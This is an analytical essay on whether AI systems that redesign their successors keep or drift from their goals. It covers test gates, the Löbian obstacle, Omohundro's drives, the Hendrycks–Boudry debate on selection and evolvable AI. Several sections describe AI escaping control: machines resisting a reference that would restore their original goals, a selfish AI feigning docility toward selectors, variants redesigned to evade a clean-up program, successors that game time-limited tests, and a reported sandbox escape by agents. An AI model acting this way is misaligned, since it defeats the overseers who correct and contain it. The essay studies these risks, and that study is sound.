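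Such small contributions can add up to complicated structures in organisms because genes preserve the results. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, after which another gene that depends on it can start to spread. Companies pass on too little for improvements to accumulate this way, and he compares them with stars. Lasting longer makes long-lived stars more common in the sky, but they don't pass their longevity on to other stars, so nobody expects to find machinery inside stars for burning longer.

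Machines that redesign their successors fall somewhere between genes and companies. They can copy a file as faithfully as a cell copies DNA, but each redesign replaces part of what selection had favoured, and a lineage of elaborate machines may last dozens of generations instead of thousands. Selection would therefore produce very little of their complicated machinery.

The argument is weaker for simple traits. In the worked example z is a single number, and selection can raise it by 0.25 in 100 generations without any invention. Bits also measure only how much of a design selection had to specify, so a one-bit choice can have large effects. If a company chooses between two finished models because one of them writes better code, and that model also has an altered goal, the choice determines which goal the next generation starts from.

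The source of the designer's own bits also matters. Yudkowsky's companies get theirs from people, whose basic wants change little from one company to the next. A machine that designs its successor chooses according to goals it got from its own maker, so an error in those goals can influence thousands of bits of the new design at once.

### Why error correction needs a reference

The correction towards z* worked because the target stayed fixed and each maker could measure its distance from it. With a checksum, the target is the stored design, which a redesign replaces. If the redesign also alters the machine's goals, the new checksum will protect the altered goals.

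A lineage needs a way to tell whether a new design that is supposed to differ from the old one in some respects has stayed the same in others. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this is harder than copying. Von Neumann's automaton needed only a complete description of its structure, while a machine that improves itself needs a complete description of its function, meaning what it will do. A neural network's structure is easy to list because it is a file of numbers, but nobody can tell from those numbers how the network will behave.

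Makers could still test a successor's behaviour, compare it with a written specification, or prove something about it.

### What tests can guarantee

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) worked out what an automatic test, which they call a gate, can guarantee in principle. The gate receives the current program p and a proposed successor q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q. Ideally it would be sound, never accepting a q that is no better than p, and complete, never rejecting a q that is better. They proved that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

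Their proof scores a program 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores it 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so it scores 0. Now write a successor q that contains a copy of the gate, runs the gate on p and q, and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate was wrong to accept it.
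- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own full text in this way. A gate that flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time is also impossible, because an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of flips, find the majority verdict and so become the perfect gate that the proof rules out. Moser and colleagues also considered an easier task, in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals that contains one. This too is impossible in general, because whatever generates the list can include a contrary program like q.

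Despite the theorem, a cautious maker can keep bad successors out by also rejecting some good ones. A gate that rejects everything, for example, is sound. The proof shows only that a program like q exists, and a maker that isn't trying to defeat the gate might never propose one. But a maker that trains its successors to pass the gate could unintentionally move closer to proposing one.

Moser and colleagues' result about limited tests is more worrying in practice. Real tests stop after a fixed time and consider a fixed number of candidates. Under those limits, a gate can run every candidate and guarantee that the accepted one has a higher test score than its maker. They constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, each robot in a series could work a little better than the last during a one-hour trial and a little worse in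 every hour after it. The true score keeps falling along this chain, whereas a lineage corrected towards a slightly wrong z* would stay at a steady distance from the right one.

Testers can reduce this risk by running trials of different lengths and keeping some of them secret from the maker. They should also compare each successor with the first machine in the lineage, not only with its maker. If each successor may be up to 1% worse than its maker, the total loss can reach 63% over 100 generations, but a 1% limit relative to the first machine keeps the total loss to at most 1%.

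### What a written specification leaves out

A written specification can serve as a fixed reference because it need not change when the design does. But it has to describe what people actually want, and a precise specification can easily describe the wrong thing. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on how powerful AI systems would behave, Omohundro (2009) imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its stated goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can simply increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro proposes stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. That makes the specification better but harder to check, since someone has to observe the games instead of reading a register.

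*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, uses the term "value loading" for the difficulty of getting the intended goals into another agent. It notes that a maker faces this problem more directly when it builds a separate agent than when it relies on its own future self. The problem is worse with a trained network, because no line in the file states what the network is trying to do. Engineers can compare the specification only with the network's behaviour, so they must again rely on tests.

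The maker also must not be able to edit the specification. If the workshop robot is allowed to edit the document that defines its successors' purpose, the document will change to match the robot's current goals, as in the worked example where nothing corrects the lineage's drift.

### Proofs and the Löbian obstacle

Unlike tests, proofs can cover every situation, including those that no trial would reach. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports that the machine may also change its goals, but only after proving that the change is useful according to its current goals.

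Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked in 2013 whether a machine that relies on proofs could approve a successor that does the same. They found a problem they named the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a robot acts only when a formal system T, consisting of axioms and rules of proof, proves that the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, the robot must prove that building it is safe. It can prove that the successor will do only what T proves safe. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it also has to prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe. A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that T can't prove this about itself in general.

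Let φ be any statement at all. The argument runs:

1. Construct a sentence L that says "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proves L, then T can also confirm that it has proved L, and by putting the two together it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Suppose T also trusts its own proofs, so that it proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combined with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then φ", which is L itself.
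4. T has therefore proved L, and by step 2 it proves φ.

Since φ could be any statement, a robot that trusted all its own proofs could prove that any action is safe, even a dangerous one.

The robot could still trust a successor that used a weaker system than its own. But each generation would then be able to prove less than its maker, and eventually no weaker system worth using would be left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways for each machine to approve a successor as strong as itself, but these methods are contrived. One makes every machine in the chain believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

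*Embedded Agency* describes agents that trust their future selves without any reason. They tend to be consistent, but they may put a task off forever because they are always sure they will do it later. The survey also calls for trust that doesn't depend on predicting exactly what the successor will do, since a maker that could predict every move of a more capable successor would hardly need to build it.

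Later work suggests that the obstacle may be avoidable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two replacements that avoid this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for an agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs. It studies an agent that always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, and shows that under certain assumptions this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

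Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. In their most realistic theorem, each self-modification can change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have picked it. They present the results as sketches and suspect that some limits on self-modification will remain even in better theorems, because an agent that changes itself permanently can't observe all the consequences in finite time.

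*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* concludes that such results limit self-improvement without making it impossible, and proposes that a machine accept approximate trust in its successor over a limited period. This compromise is sensible, but it loses the main advantage of proof because it doesn't cover what happens after the period ends. Even a full proof would show only that the successor meets its written specification, which could contain mistakes.

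### Whether a machine would preserve its own goals

Perhaps nobody would need to impose a reference if machines were motivated to keep their goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would be. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. A machine that pursues a goal judges every possible action, including changing that goal, by how well it serves the current goal. Someone who loves books would not take a pill that made them want to burn books, because they would then burn them. For the same reason, a machine has grounds to reject any redesign that would replace its goals, and to guard those goals against accident and tampering.

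Omohundro also expected such machines to remove their weaknesses more thoroughly than evolution does. Natural selection and economic competition remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that examines its own design can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, including any that might corrupt its goals. If he is right, a lineage that redesigns itself could keep its goals more stable than one that changes through copying errors, contrary to the worry raised by the worked example.

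Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. A machine whose goal refers to itself, such as making the goal stored in its memory equal zero, could achieve it by rewriting that memory. A machine with a very long goal might save storage by deleting parts it never expected to use. And a machine might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show its rivals the change, so that they believed it would retaliate even at a loss to itself. Omohundro thought the first two unlikely. The third is more plausible because the change serves the machine's old goals, but it works only if a rival can verify it.

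*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) turned the argument into theorems, and the results depend on how the agent evaluates the future. An agent that judges the future by the goals it will have then may give itself trivially easy goals and stop doing anything useful. An agent that uses its present goals, but doesn't realise that modifying itself will change how it acts, is indifferent to modifying itself and so may damage itself. Only an agent that judges the future by its present goals and foresees the effects of modification is safe, and the proof requires that it choose optimally from the start.

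Some existing machine learning methods do not meet these conditions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), systems that learn which actions lead to reward without modelling the world do not evaluate future scenarios by their current goals. Others, including the widely used Q-learning, do not predict how a modification will affect their later behaviour. The goals themselves must also not favour modification, and the review warns that goals learned from data may break this condition.

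Omohundro recognised that a machine's first goals may be unclear and only implicit in an algorithm. He expected the machine to work out what they were and write them down before making larger changes, so that future versions would serve them. But writing down an unclear goal means choosing between several readings of it, and that choice is itself a redesign. If the workshop robot has learned to keep its shelves full, it could record its goal as having full shelves or as having satisfied customers. Both fit everything it has done so far, but its successors would behave very differently depending on which it wrote.

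The argument also doesn't cover side effects, because a motive to preserve goals influences only the changes a maker knows about. A maker that retrains its successor to write better software may intend to keep the old goals and still shift them, just as the robot that lengthened an arm caused crooked screws without intending to. How often this happens is an empirical question, and some experiments with language models now address it.

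The effect of limited foresight depends on the kind of limit. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) compares four flaws an agent might have: a somewhat inaccurate model of its environment, too much or too little concern for the distant future, goals that don't quite match human values, and occasional failure to choose the best action. The misalignment from the first three does not grow over time, but misalignment from the last can grow exponentially, presumably because an agent that sometimes chooses badly may design a successor that chooses worse still. As an illustration, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 that rose by 10% per generation would pass 1 in 10 after 49 generations.

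This fits awkwardly with Omohundro's view that a machine would deliberate carefully before modifying itself. More deliberation should reduce the number of bad choices, but the exponential result depends on each bad choice making further ones more likely, not on there being many. A machine that never made a bad choice would be the perfectly rational agent of the earlier theorems.

Even where Omohundro's argument holds, it gives a machine reason to preserve the goals it has now. If a side effect of its maker's work has already shifted those goals, the machine has as much reason to preserve the shifted goals as it would have had to preserve the original ones. In the worked example, such a machine would be a maker that takes its own z as the target. Goal preservation could therefore stop a lineage from drifting further but make earlier drift permanent.

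A machine whose goals had changed could also resist any reference that people keep for it. In a talk, Omohundro warned that a machine would treat barriers to a useful self-modification as problems to solve, and might build other machines to do what it could not do itself. For a machine with new goals, a written specification that called for restoring the old ones would be such a barrier.

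## The dispute over whether designed change is still natural selection

Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a lineage that redesigns itself still evolves by natural selection, and their predictions about such machines depend on the answer. Natural selection has produced many animals that protect themselves and take resources from others. If it also shapes AI systems, they might come to behave the same way without anyone wanting it, but if designers' choices replace it, the systems' behavior will depend on what the designers want.

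### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the argument that started the current dispute. It has four steps:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits. The circumstances in which it favours altruism, such as kinship, are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards people.
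3. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken the safety measures that could have counteracted selection.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI can do everything the first one can and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

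Hendrycks's argument does not depend on copying errors, because he counts it as inheritance when people customise an older system, when one agent imitates another, and when agents design "similar but better agents". He imagines machines changing their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and expects those least constrained by their programmers to improve fastest and depart furthest from what those programmers intended.

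Hendrycks defines inheritance too loosely, because he accepts any similarity between one version and the next. He says that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, since developers reuse successful architectures and datasets. Godfrey-Smith's stricter test requires a successor to resemble its own maker more than it resembles other makers. An architecture that every company uses fails this test, because it leaves no differences for selection to act on. A company's private data and training methods would pass, so AI lineages probably exist, but they inherit fewer distinctive traits than Hendrycks suggests.

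The word "selfish" causes a bigger problem, because Hendrycks uses it for any behaviour that spreads a system's information to others' detriment, whether or not the system intends this. In this sense, a parasite called the lancet liver fluke is selfish when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat the ant. An AI that does a job well and leaves a person unemployed is often selfish in this sense too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, also applies the word to an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret.

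This definition almost guarantees the conclusion, because any AI that sells well by replacing workers counts as selfish. But Hendrycks also takes selfishness to mean that the most influential systems "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". An obedient, popular assistant could be selfish in the first sense but not the second, and his argument supports the claim about the first kind of selfishness much better.

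Hendrycks offers his account as an alternative to those in which a machine reasons its way to dangerous behaviour, such as Omohundro's argument about drives. An AI that has become hard to remove from a company's daily work is more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to switch off, even if neither has thought about its survival. He concludes that selection on AI systems is certain and that only its intensity is in doubt. However, the intensity could determine whether a change takes a few generations or billions, as in the worked example based on the Price equation.

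### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, but for centuries breeders have favoured obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He uses a broad meaning that includes breeding when he argues that AI systems will meet the conditions, but his evidence that selection leads to selfishness comes from wild animals, which undergo what Boudry and Friederich call blind selection because nobody controls their reproduction.

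To describe the difference, they borrow the idea of a Darwinian space from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension of the space is a feature that makes a population more or less typical of Darwinian evolution, and each population has a position in it. Bacteria in a dish are close to the typical case, while empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, are far from it. The next table applies some of these dimensions to machines that redesign their successors.

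| Dimension | Typical Darwinian population | Machines that redesign their successors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | As high as the maker can afford |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything from one edit to a new design |
| Ancestry | One or two parents | Ideas from many unrelated machines |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth: similar designs do about equally well | May be rugged, since a designer can skip the failures between two good designs |
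| Foresight | None | Makers predict the effects of changes |

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. They ask whether the mutations in AI evolution will be copying errors or designers' choices, and complain that Hendrycks gives no clear answer. The figures for digital copying suggest that designers' choices will dominate.

They also distinguish guided variation, in which someone chooses the changes, from guided selection, in which someone chooses which changed versions reproduce. In their view, guided selection matters more, because an intelligent selector can steer a population even if every change is random. Dog breeding supports this, since breeders had no control over mutation.

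A breeder can choose only among the puppies that are born. Suppose a workshop robot offers its owner four designs for a successor, and all four share the robot's own habit of hoarding spare parts. The owner can pick the fastest or the cheapest, but can avoid the hoarding only by refusing all four. When one maker proposes every candidate, its biases can matter more than the selector's preferences. In the Price equation, a change that every successor shares belongs entirely to the transmission term.

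Hendrycks could reply that competition will override the breeders' preferences. He points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, whereas developers now choose neural networks because they perform better, even though nobody fully understands them. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made other risky technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, although some critics expected competition to erode its standards.

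They concede that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft or reactors and is harder to understand. They respond that plant breeders also worked for centuries without understanding inheritance, though some of their crops, including many potato varieties, turned poisonous. The potatoes are good evidence against blind selection as the source of the danger, but they also show that a careful selector can get a harmful trait along with the one it wanted. Passengers could punish Pan Am because the failure was public, whereas buyers of an AI model can't punish a fault in its goals that they never see.

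Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. They call this nearly circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to pretend. Their reply works against the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but not if the first selfish trait is a side effect of redesign, since pretence could then protect the trait from the selectors in every later generation. They accept that such a scenario could be catastrophic but set it aside because it isn't Darwinian.

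### Who proposes, who selects and whose goals count

Boudry and Friederich extend their argument to machines that people no longer control. They say a superintelligent machine would plan its own evolution, because it would have no reason to leave its development to a "bumbling process". Selection would then be no blinder than in dog breeding.

The machine's foresight would make selection less blind, but dogs became meek because people were the breeders and wanted meek dogs. A machine that breeds its own successors would apply its own preferences. It helps to ask separately who proposes the changes, who selects among them, and whose goals set the standard for success:

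| Case | Who proposes changes | Who selects | Whose goals set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | Nobody; mutations are random | Breeders | The breeders' |
| Wild bacteria | Nobody; mutations are random | The environment | Nobody's |
| AI models for sale | Engineers, with help from models | Companies, customers and regulators | A mixture of theirs |
| One machine planning its successors | The machine | The machine | Its own, wherever it got them |
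| Several such machines in open competition | Each machine | Competition | Nobody's overall |

In the last case, no machine plans which lineages will grow, even if each plans its successors carefully. Boudry and Friederich recognise this pattern in markets, where competition can produce results that no company intended. They are not very worried about markets because customers and regulators help set the standard. Machines competing outside human control would have neither, so selection between the lineages could be blind even if every change within them was deliberate.

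Students of human culture have long worked with this combination. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed mathematical models of cultural evolution, also used the term guided variation for a process in which people learn a practice, improve it by their own judgement and pass on the improved version. A population can change in this way without selection. If every robot builds its successor with an arm length that closes half the gap between its own and the 80 centimetres it considers best, a lineage that starts at 64 centimetres will go to 72, 76 and then 78, even if every robot leaves the same number of successors.

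Selection can then sort the deliberately improved versions by their success, as in Hendrycks's example of web browsers. Engineers added tabs and pop-up blockers, and users spread some browsers and abandoned others, including Internet Explorer, which Microsoft had built into its business.

Once makers guide the changes, selection can also act on the standards by which they judge designs. Suppose half the robots judge an arm by how many shelves it fills, and the other half by how quickly it can build another robot. Both groups improve their designs intelligently and succeed by their own standards. If the fast builders leave 10% more successors per generation, they will outnumber the shelf-fillers by more than 100 to 1 after 50 generations, even though no robot chose this shift in standards. The shift requires successors to inherit their makers' standards reliably. If each new robot picked up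 its standard at random, the fast builders' advantage would disappear in every generation.

### Evolvable AI and escape from control

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They call an AI system evolvable if it can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their central distinction is between a breeder setting, in which people control which systems reproduce, and an ecosystem setting, in which open competition determines which ones do.

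*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says AI is expected to evolve faster than organisms because AI systems could inherit traits that their makers acquired and could improve "by design" instead of waiting for useful mutations. Such systems could be dangerous without superhuman intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and machines that copied themselves efficiently would eventually compete with people for resources.

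The summary also warns that imperfect control of reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape that control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The comparison holds only if the machines differ in that ability and pass the difference on. If they were identical and unable to change, any that survived an attempt to destroy them would have survived by luck, and the next attempt would work equally well.

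The machines' chance of escape also depends on where new variants come from. Suppose a million machines are copying themselves without permission. Each makes ten copies and then breaks down, and a clean-up program destroys 99% of the copies. The population shrinks tenfold in each generation and dies out after making about 11 million copies. If the program destroyed only half the copies of some variant, each machine of that variant would leave an average of five survivors instead of 0.1, and the variant would multiply.

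If copying errors produce a variant that evades detection once in a billion copies, the chance that one appears in time is about 1%. If the machines can work out how the program detects them and redesign a copy to evade it once in a million attempts, about 11 such variants will appear. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same imperfect control can succeed against copying errors and fail against directed redesign.

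In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a response to the paper, Boudry says the breeder and ecosystem settings closely resemble domestication and ferality. A feral animal is a domesticated one that has regained control of its own reproduction. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be dangerous but thinks it is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest.

A longer version, Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their main objection to the comparison with domestic animals. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which did not affect people's ability to control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which could make them harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

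The chess example shows that ability does not automatically bring a motive to escape. However, a chess program's abilities are useless outside chess, whereas the ability to write software and manage computers could help a system copy itself. If such systems were already reproducing without permission, those better at avoiding detection would leave more copies, even if none had a motive to escape.

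The two sides also classify current methods differently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry places it firmly in the breeder setting because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce offspring. Both descriptions are partly right, since the agents propose the changes themselves. Tierra, a simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is a clearer example of an ecosystem. It produced parasites that nobody had designed, though its programs could not leave the simulation.

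Freely downloadable models are a harder case because thousands of users can modify and copy them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry thinks it resembles traditional farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different preferences are less likely to produce a single dangerous type. That is true for traits on which the breeders disagree, but almost every dog breed tolerates people because almost every owner wanted that. If users of very different models all preferred models that keep working without supervision, their choices would make that trait common too.

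In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) find the two settings useful but say that regulators can't act on them without measurable thresholds. The abstract of the April paper, as The Living Library reproduces it, proposes controlling replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. Rana and Singh would assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. This would suit machines that redesign each other better than testing one model would, because the capacity to evolve depends on how changes pass from one system to the next.

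### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticism into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", which argued that the April paper had overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* on 2 July that even breeding can go wrong. They argued that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their phenotype, or outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

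In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way. They chose dogs by looks and temperament for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

He is right that the method is old, but one bad dog can do only limited harm, whereas every copy of a model shares the same fault. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million tasks. A test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. If copies of the model handle ten million tasks a day, the failure will occur about ten times a day.

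Müller and colleagues also argue that deceptive AI systems could gain influence over people and use it to start reproducing. Boudry doubts that language models deceive in the relevant sense. A moth's deceptive wing pattern serves an interest because it helps the genes behind it spread. A deployed model's false statement, he says, does not help the model propagate, so it only looks like deception. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems trying to survive.

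This distinction is less sharp than Boudry makes it. The moth doesn't benefit from future generations either, because selection preserves the genes and the moth dies. Similarly, if false answers help a model pass a test, and its developer therefore keeps its weights or training method, whatever produced those answers will spread. Hendrycks describes a simple version, in which people reward statements they believe to be true and so reinforce errors that match their own. Boudry's earlier essay has a better reply, which is that developers usually respond to deception by retraining against it. That puts deception at a disadvantage if they notice it.

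He also separates two meanings of "goal", since evolved creatures have permanent drives tied to their own survival, while programs have narrow targets and would wait for instructions forever. A commenter objected that in July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents took steps their operators had not authorised, which counts against the claim that such systems only wait for instructions. But the incident isn't evidence of Darwinian evolution unless later systems inherited something because the attack succeeded.

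The same gap weakens Müller and colleagues' evidence for urgency. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to do so. As they acknowledge, evolution did not produce this behaviour. Exact copying increases the number of machines but adds no variation for selection to act on. A runaway population of machines that also modified themselves would have variation from the start, so self-copying and self-modification are more dangerous together than either is alone.

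The two sides are closer on policy than on theory. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious harm. Boudry distrusts the principle because it doesn't account for what people lose by giving up a useful technology, and he blames it for opposition to nuclear power and for delays to a COVID vaccine. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. He thinks people could contain feral AI much as they contain computer viruses, in an arms race with no permanent winner.

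### Selection through effects nobody tracks

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of his mentor Forrest Landry, makes a more sweeping claim in *Deconfusing AI and Evolution*. He argues that no controller, human or artificial, could keep a fully autonomous AI safe indefinitely. By this he means an AI that keeps learning and maintains its own hardware without people. The argument runs:

1. The AI's parts wear out, so it must keep building new ones. Different parts store different code, and some of that code will do more than the rest to keep itself in existence. Selection will therefore act even within a single AI.
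2. Learning supplies new code on purpose, so selection doesn't have to wait for random mutations.
3. Selection responds to every effect that helps code to persist, while a controller can detect and correct only some effects.
4. Code whose harmful effects escape correction will therefore accumulate. Because machines and people need different physical conditions, the result will eventually kill everyone.

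The first two steps are plausible. Ellen observes that denying the first would mean assuming that none of an enormous number of variants ever had the slightest advantage. He also fairly criticizes the view that evolution must be slow and stupid because mutations are random, since code that machines have designed or learned can spread between existing machines without waiting for a new generation.

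The presence of some selection doesn't show that there is enough to defeat any controller. In the worked example, selection acted in every generation, but regular correction kept the average close to its target. Ellen would need to show that selection outpaces correction, and he says he can't calculate the rates. One commenter guessed that the effect might be too weak to measure before the Sun dies. Ellen's own upper limit is a few hundred years, which he supports by extending the historical growth in energy use until waste heat makes the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead. That forecast doesn't depend on AI or selection.

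Another commenter suspected that the argument proves too much, since it seems to imply that no autonomous machine could hold any lasting preference except for survival. They suggested storing the controller in many identical copies and letting only the systems beneath it learn. Ellen answers that comparing stored copies can't show whether a system has learned the right thing, which is true but doesn't establish that every controller must fail.

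A controller might be able to stop a variant without predicting all its effects. Selection makes some code more common, so a controller could count copies and investigate anything that spread unexpectedly, just as doctors can detect an epidemic before they know its cause. Ellen's example of a hidden threat is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats approach cats and, he says, also infects 30% of people. Surveys can measure how widely it has spread even though most carriers notice nothing. However, counting copies would fail if all the machines learned the same harmful habit at once, because no variant would be spreading at the expense of the others.

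## Experiments comparing random changes with informed ones

Ellen could not calculate how fast selection would act on machines that design their successors. Researchers have made some partial measurements in experiments where simulated organisms, robots and programs changed either at random or with help from learning or a language model. A change counts as informed here if something the maker has learned makes useful changes more likely. Directed redesign is the clearest case, but inheriting a parent's learned skills also counts.

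### Random copying errors in Avida

Avida is a simulation in which short computer programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami started each population with a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. A program earned extra processing time, and so left more copies, if it also performed logic operations on the numbers it received. The simplest operations doubled its speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two binary numbers digit by digit and reports where they match.

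EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 in which Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU and not the simpler operations. Random errors could assemble a complex function from simpler ones that selection had already preserved, but they could not produce it all at once. Harmful mutations could also contribute. In one lineage that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, a change that cut the program's reproduction rate by more than half came just before the change that produced EQU, and EQU depended on both.

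Computers normally copy short programs perfectly, so the researchers had to introduce errors. They made Avida miscopy about one instruction in 400 and occasionally insert or delete one. An instruction takes roughly 5 bits to specify, so the starting program is about 250 bits long. At the error rate of a good digital store, 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, a population of 3,600 such programs (the size they used) would have about one chance in 100,000 of making a single copying error in 10,000 generations. The experiment is strong evidence that plentiful random change can build complicated functions, but it gives no reason to expect the same from machines that copy their files well.

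### Robots that inherit what their parents learned

In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) tested a modest kind of informed change. Each of their simulated robots has a body of up to ten modules and a controller, which is a set of numbers that determines how its joints swing. Before the researchers score a newborn robot, a learning program tries 280 settings of its controller and keeps the best. In the version they call Darwinian, offspring inherit the settings their parent was born with. In the Lamarckian version, the learned settings overwrite those and pass to the offspring. Bodies and controllers mutate at random in both versions.

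The robots had 40 simulated seconds to walk to a series of target points. After 30 generations, the average score was about 25% higher in the populations that inherited learning than in those that did not. The populations with inheritance reached the others' final score by about generation 14, so they improved roughly twice as fast. Reaching that score 16 generations earlier saves about 112,000 trials per run, with 25 newborns per generation and 280 trials per newborn.

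Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to a better start. Newborns with inherited learning scored higher even before they practised, because their controllers already suited their bodies. This advantage depends on parents and offspring having similar bodies, since settings tuned for a four-legged parent would be little use to a snake-like child. In the Lamarckian version, offspring resembled their parents more closely, and the resemblance was more strongly linked to a high score.

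The populations that inherited learning also lost variety faster, and their bodies ended up more alike. This did no harm in an arena that never changed. Luo and colleagues warn that such a population might run out of variation in a changing environment, but they did not test this. They also used small populations and no physical robots.

I would not assume that the factor of two applies to other machines. A robot that took the shortest path through two targets would score about 2.54, and the best robots without inherited learning already reached about 2.5, so the best robots in the faster system could not score much higher. The slower system was also far from pure random change, because its robots learned during their lives and selection acted on the results. Neither system included a designer, since the learning program is itself trial and error on a shorter cycle and cannot work out that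 a longer leg will need a slower swing.

### Edits written by a language model

A designer that understands a program should have its largest advantage when several things have to change together. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this on a small scale in *Evolution through Large Models*. They introduced up to five bugs into a short program that adds four binary digits and reports whether the total is odd. Four bugs were wrong variable names, and the fifth was a wrong number in the last step. Each repair method then had to fix every bug in a single edit. One method altered the program's structure at random, while the other used a language model with 300 million weights, trained on changes that programmers had saved to the code-sharing site GitHub.

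The success rate of random edits fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The model's success rate held steady for up to four bugs and dropped at five, but stayed above zero.

If a random edit had one chance in 100 of correcting each bug, independently of the others, it would correct five at once about one time in 10 billion. A model that has learned to recognize misnamed variables can correct four of them with the same idea, so it has trouble only when a different kind of bug appears. No single figure can express how much faster informed change is, because the ratio depends on how many changes must be made together and rises steeply with each one.

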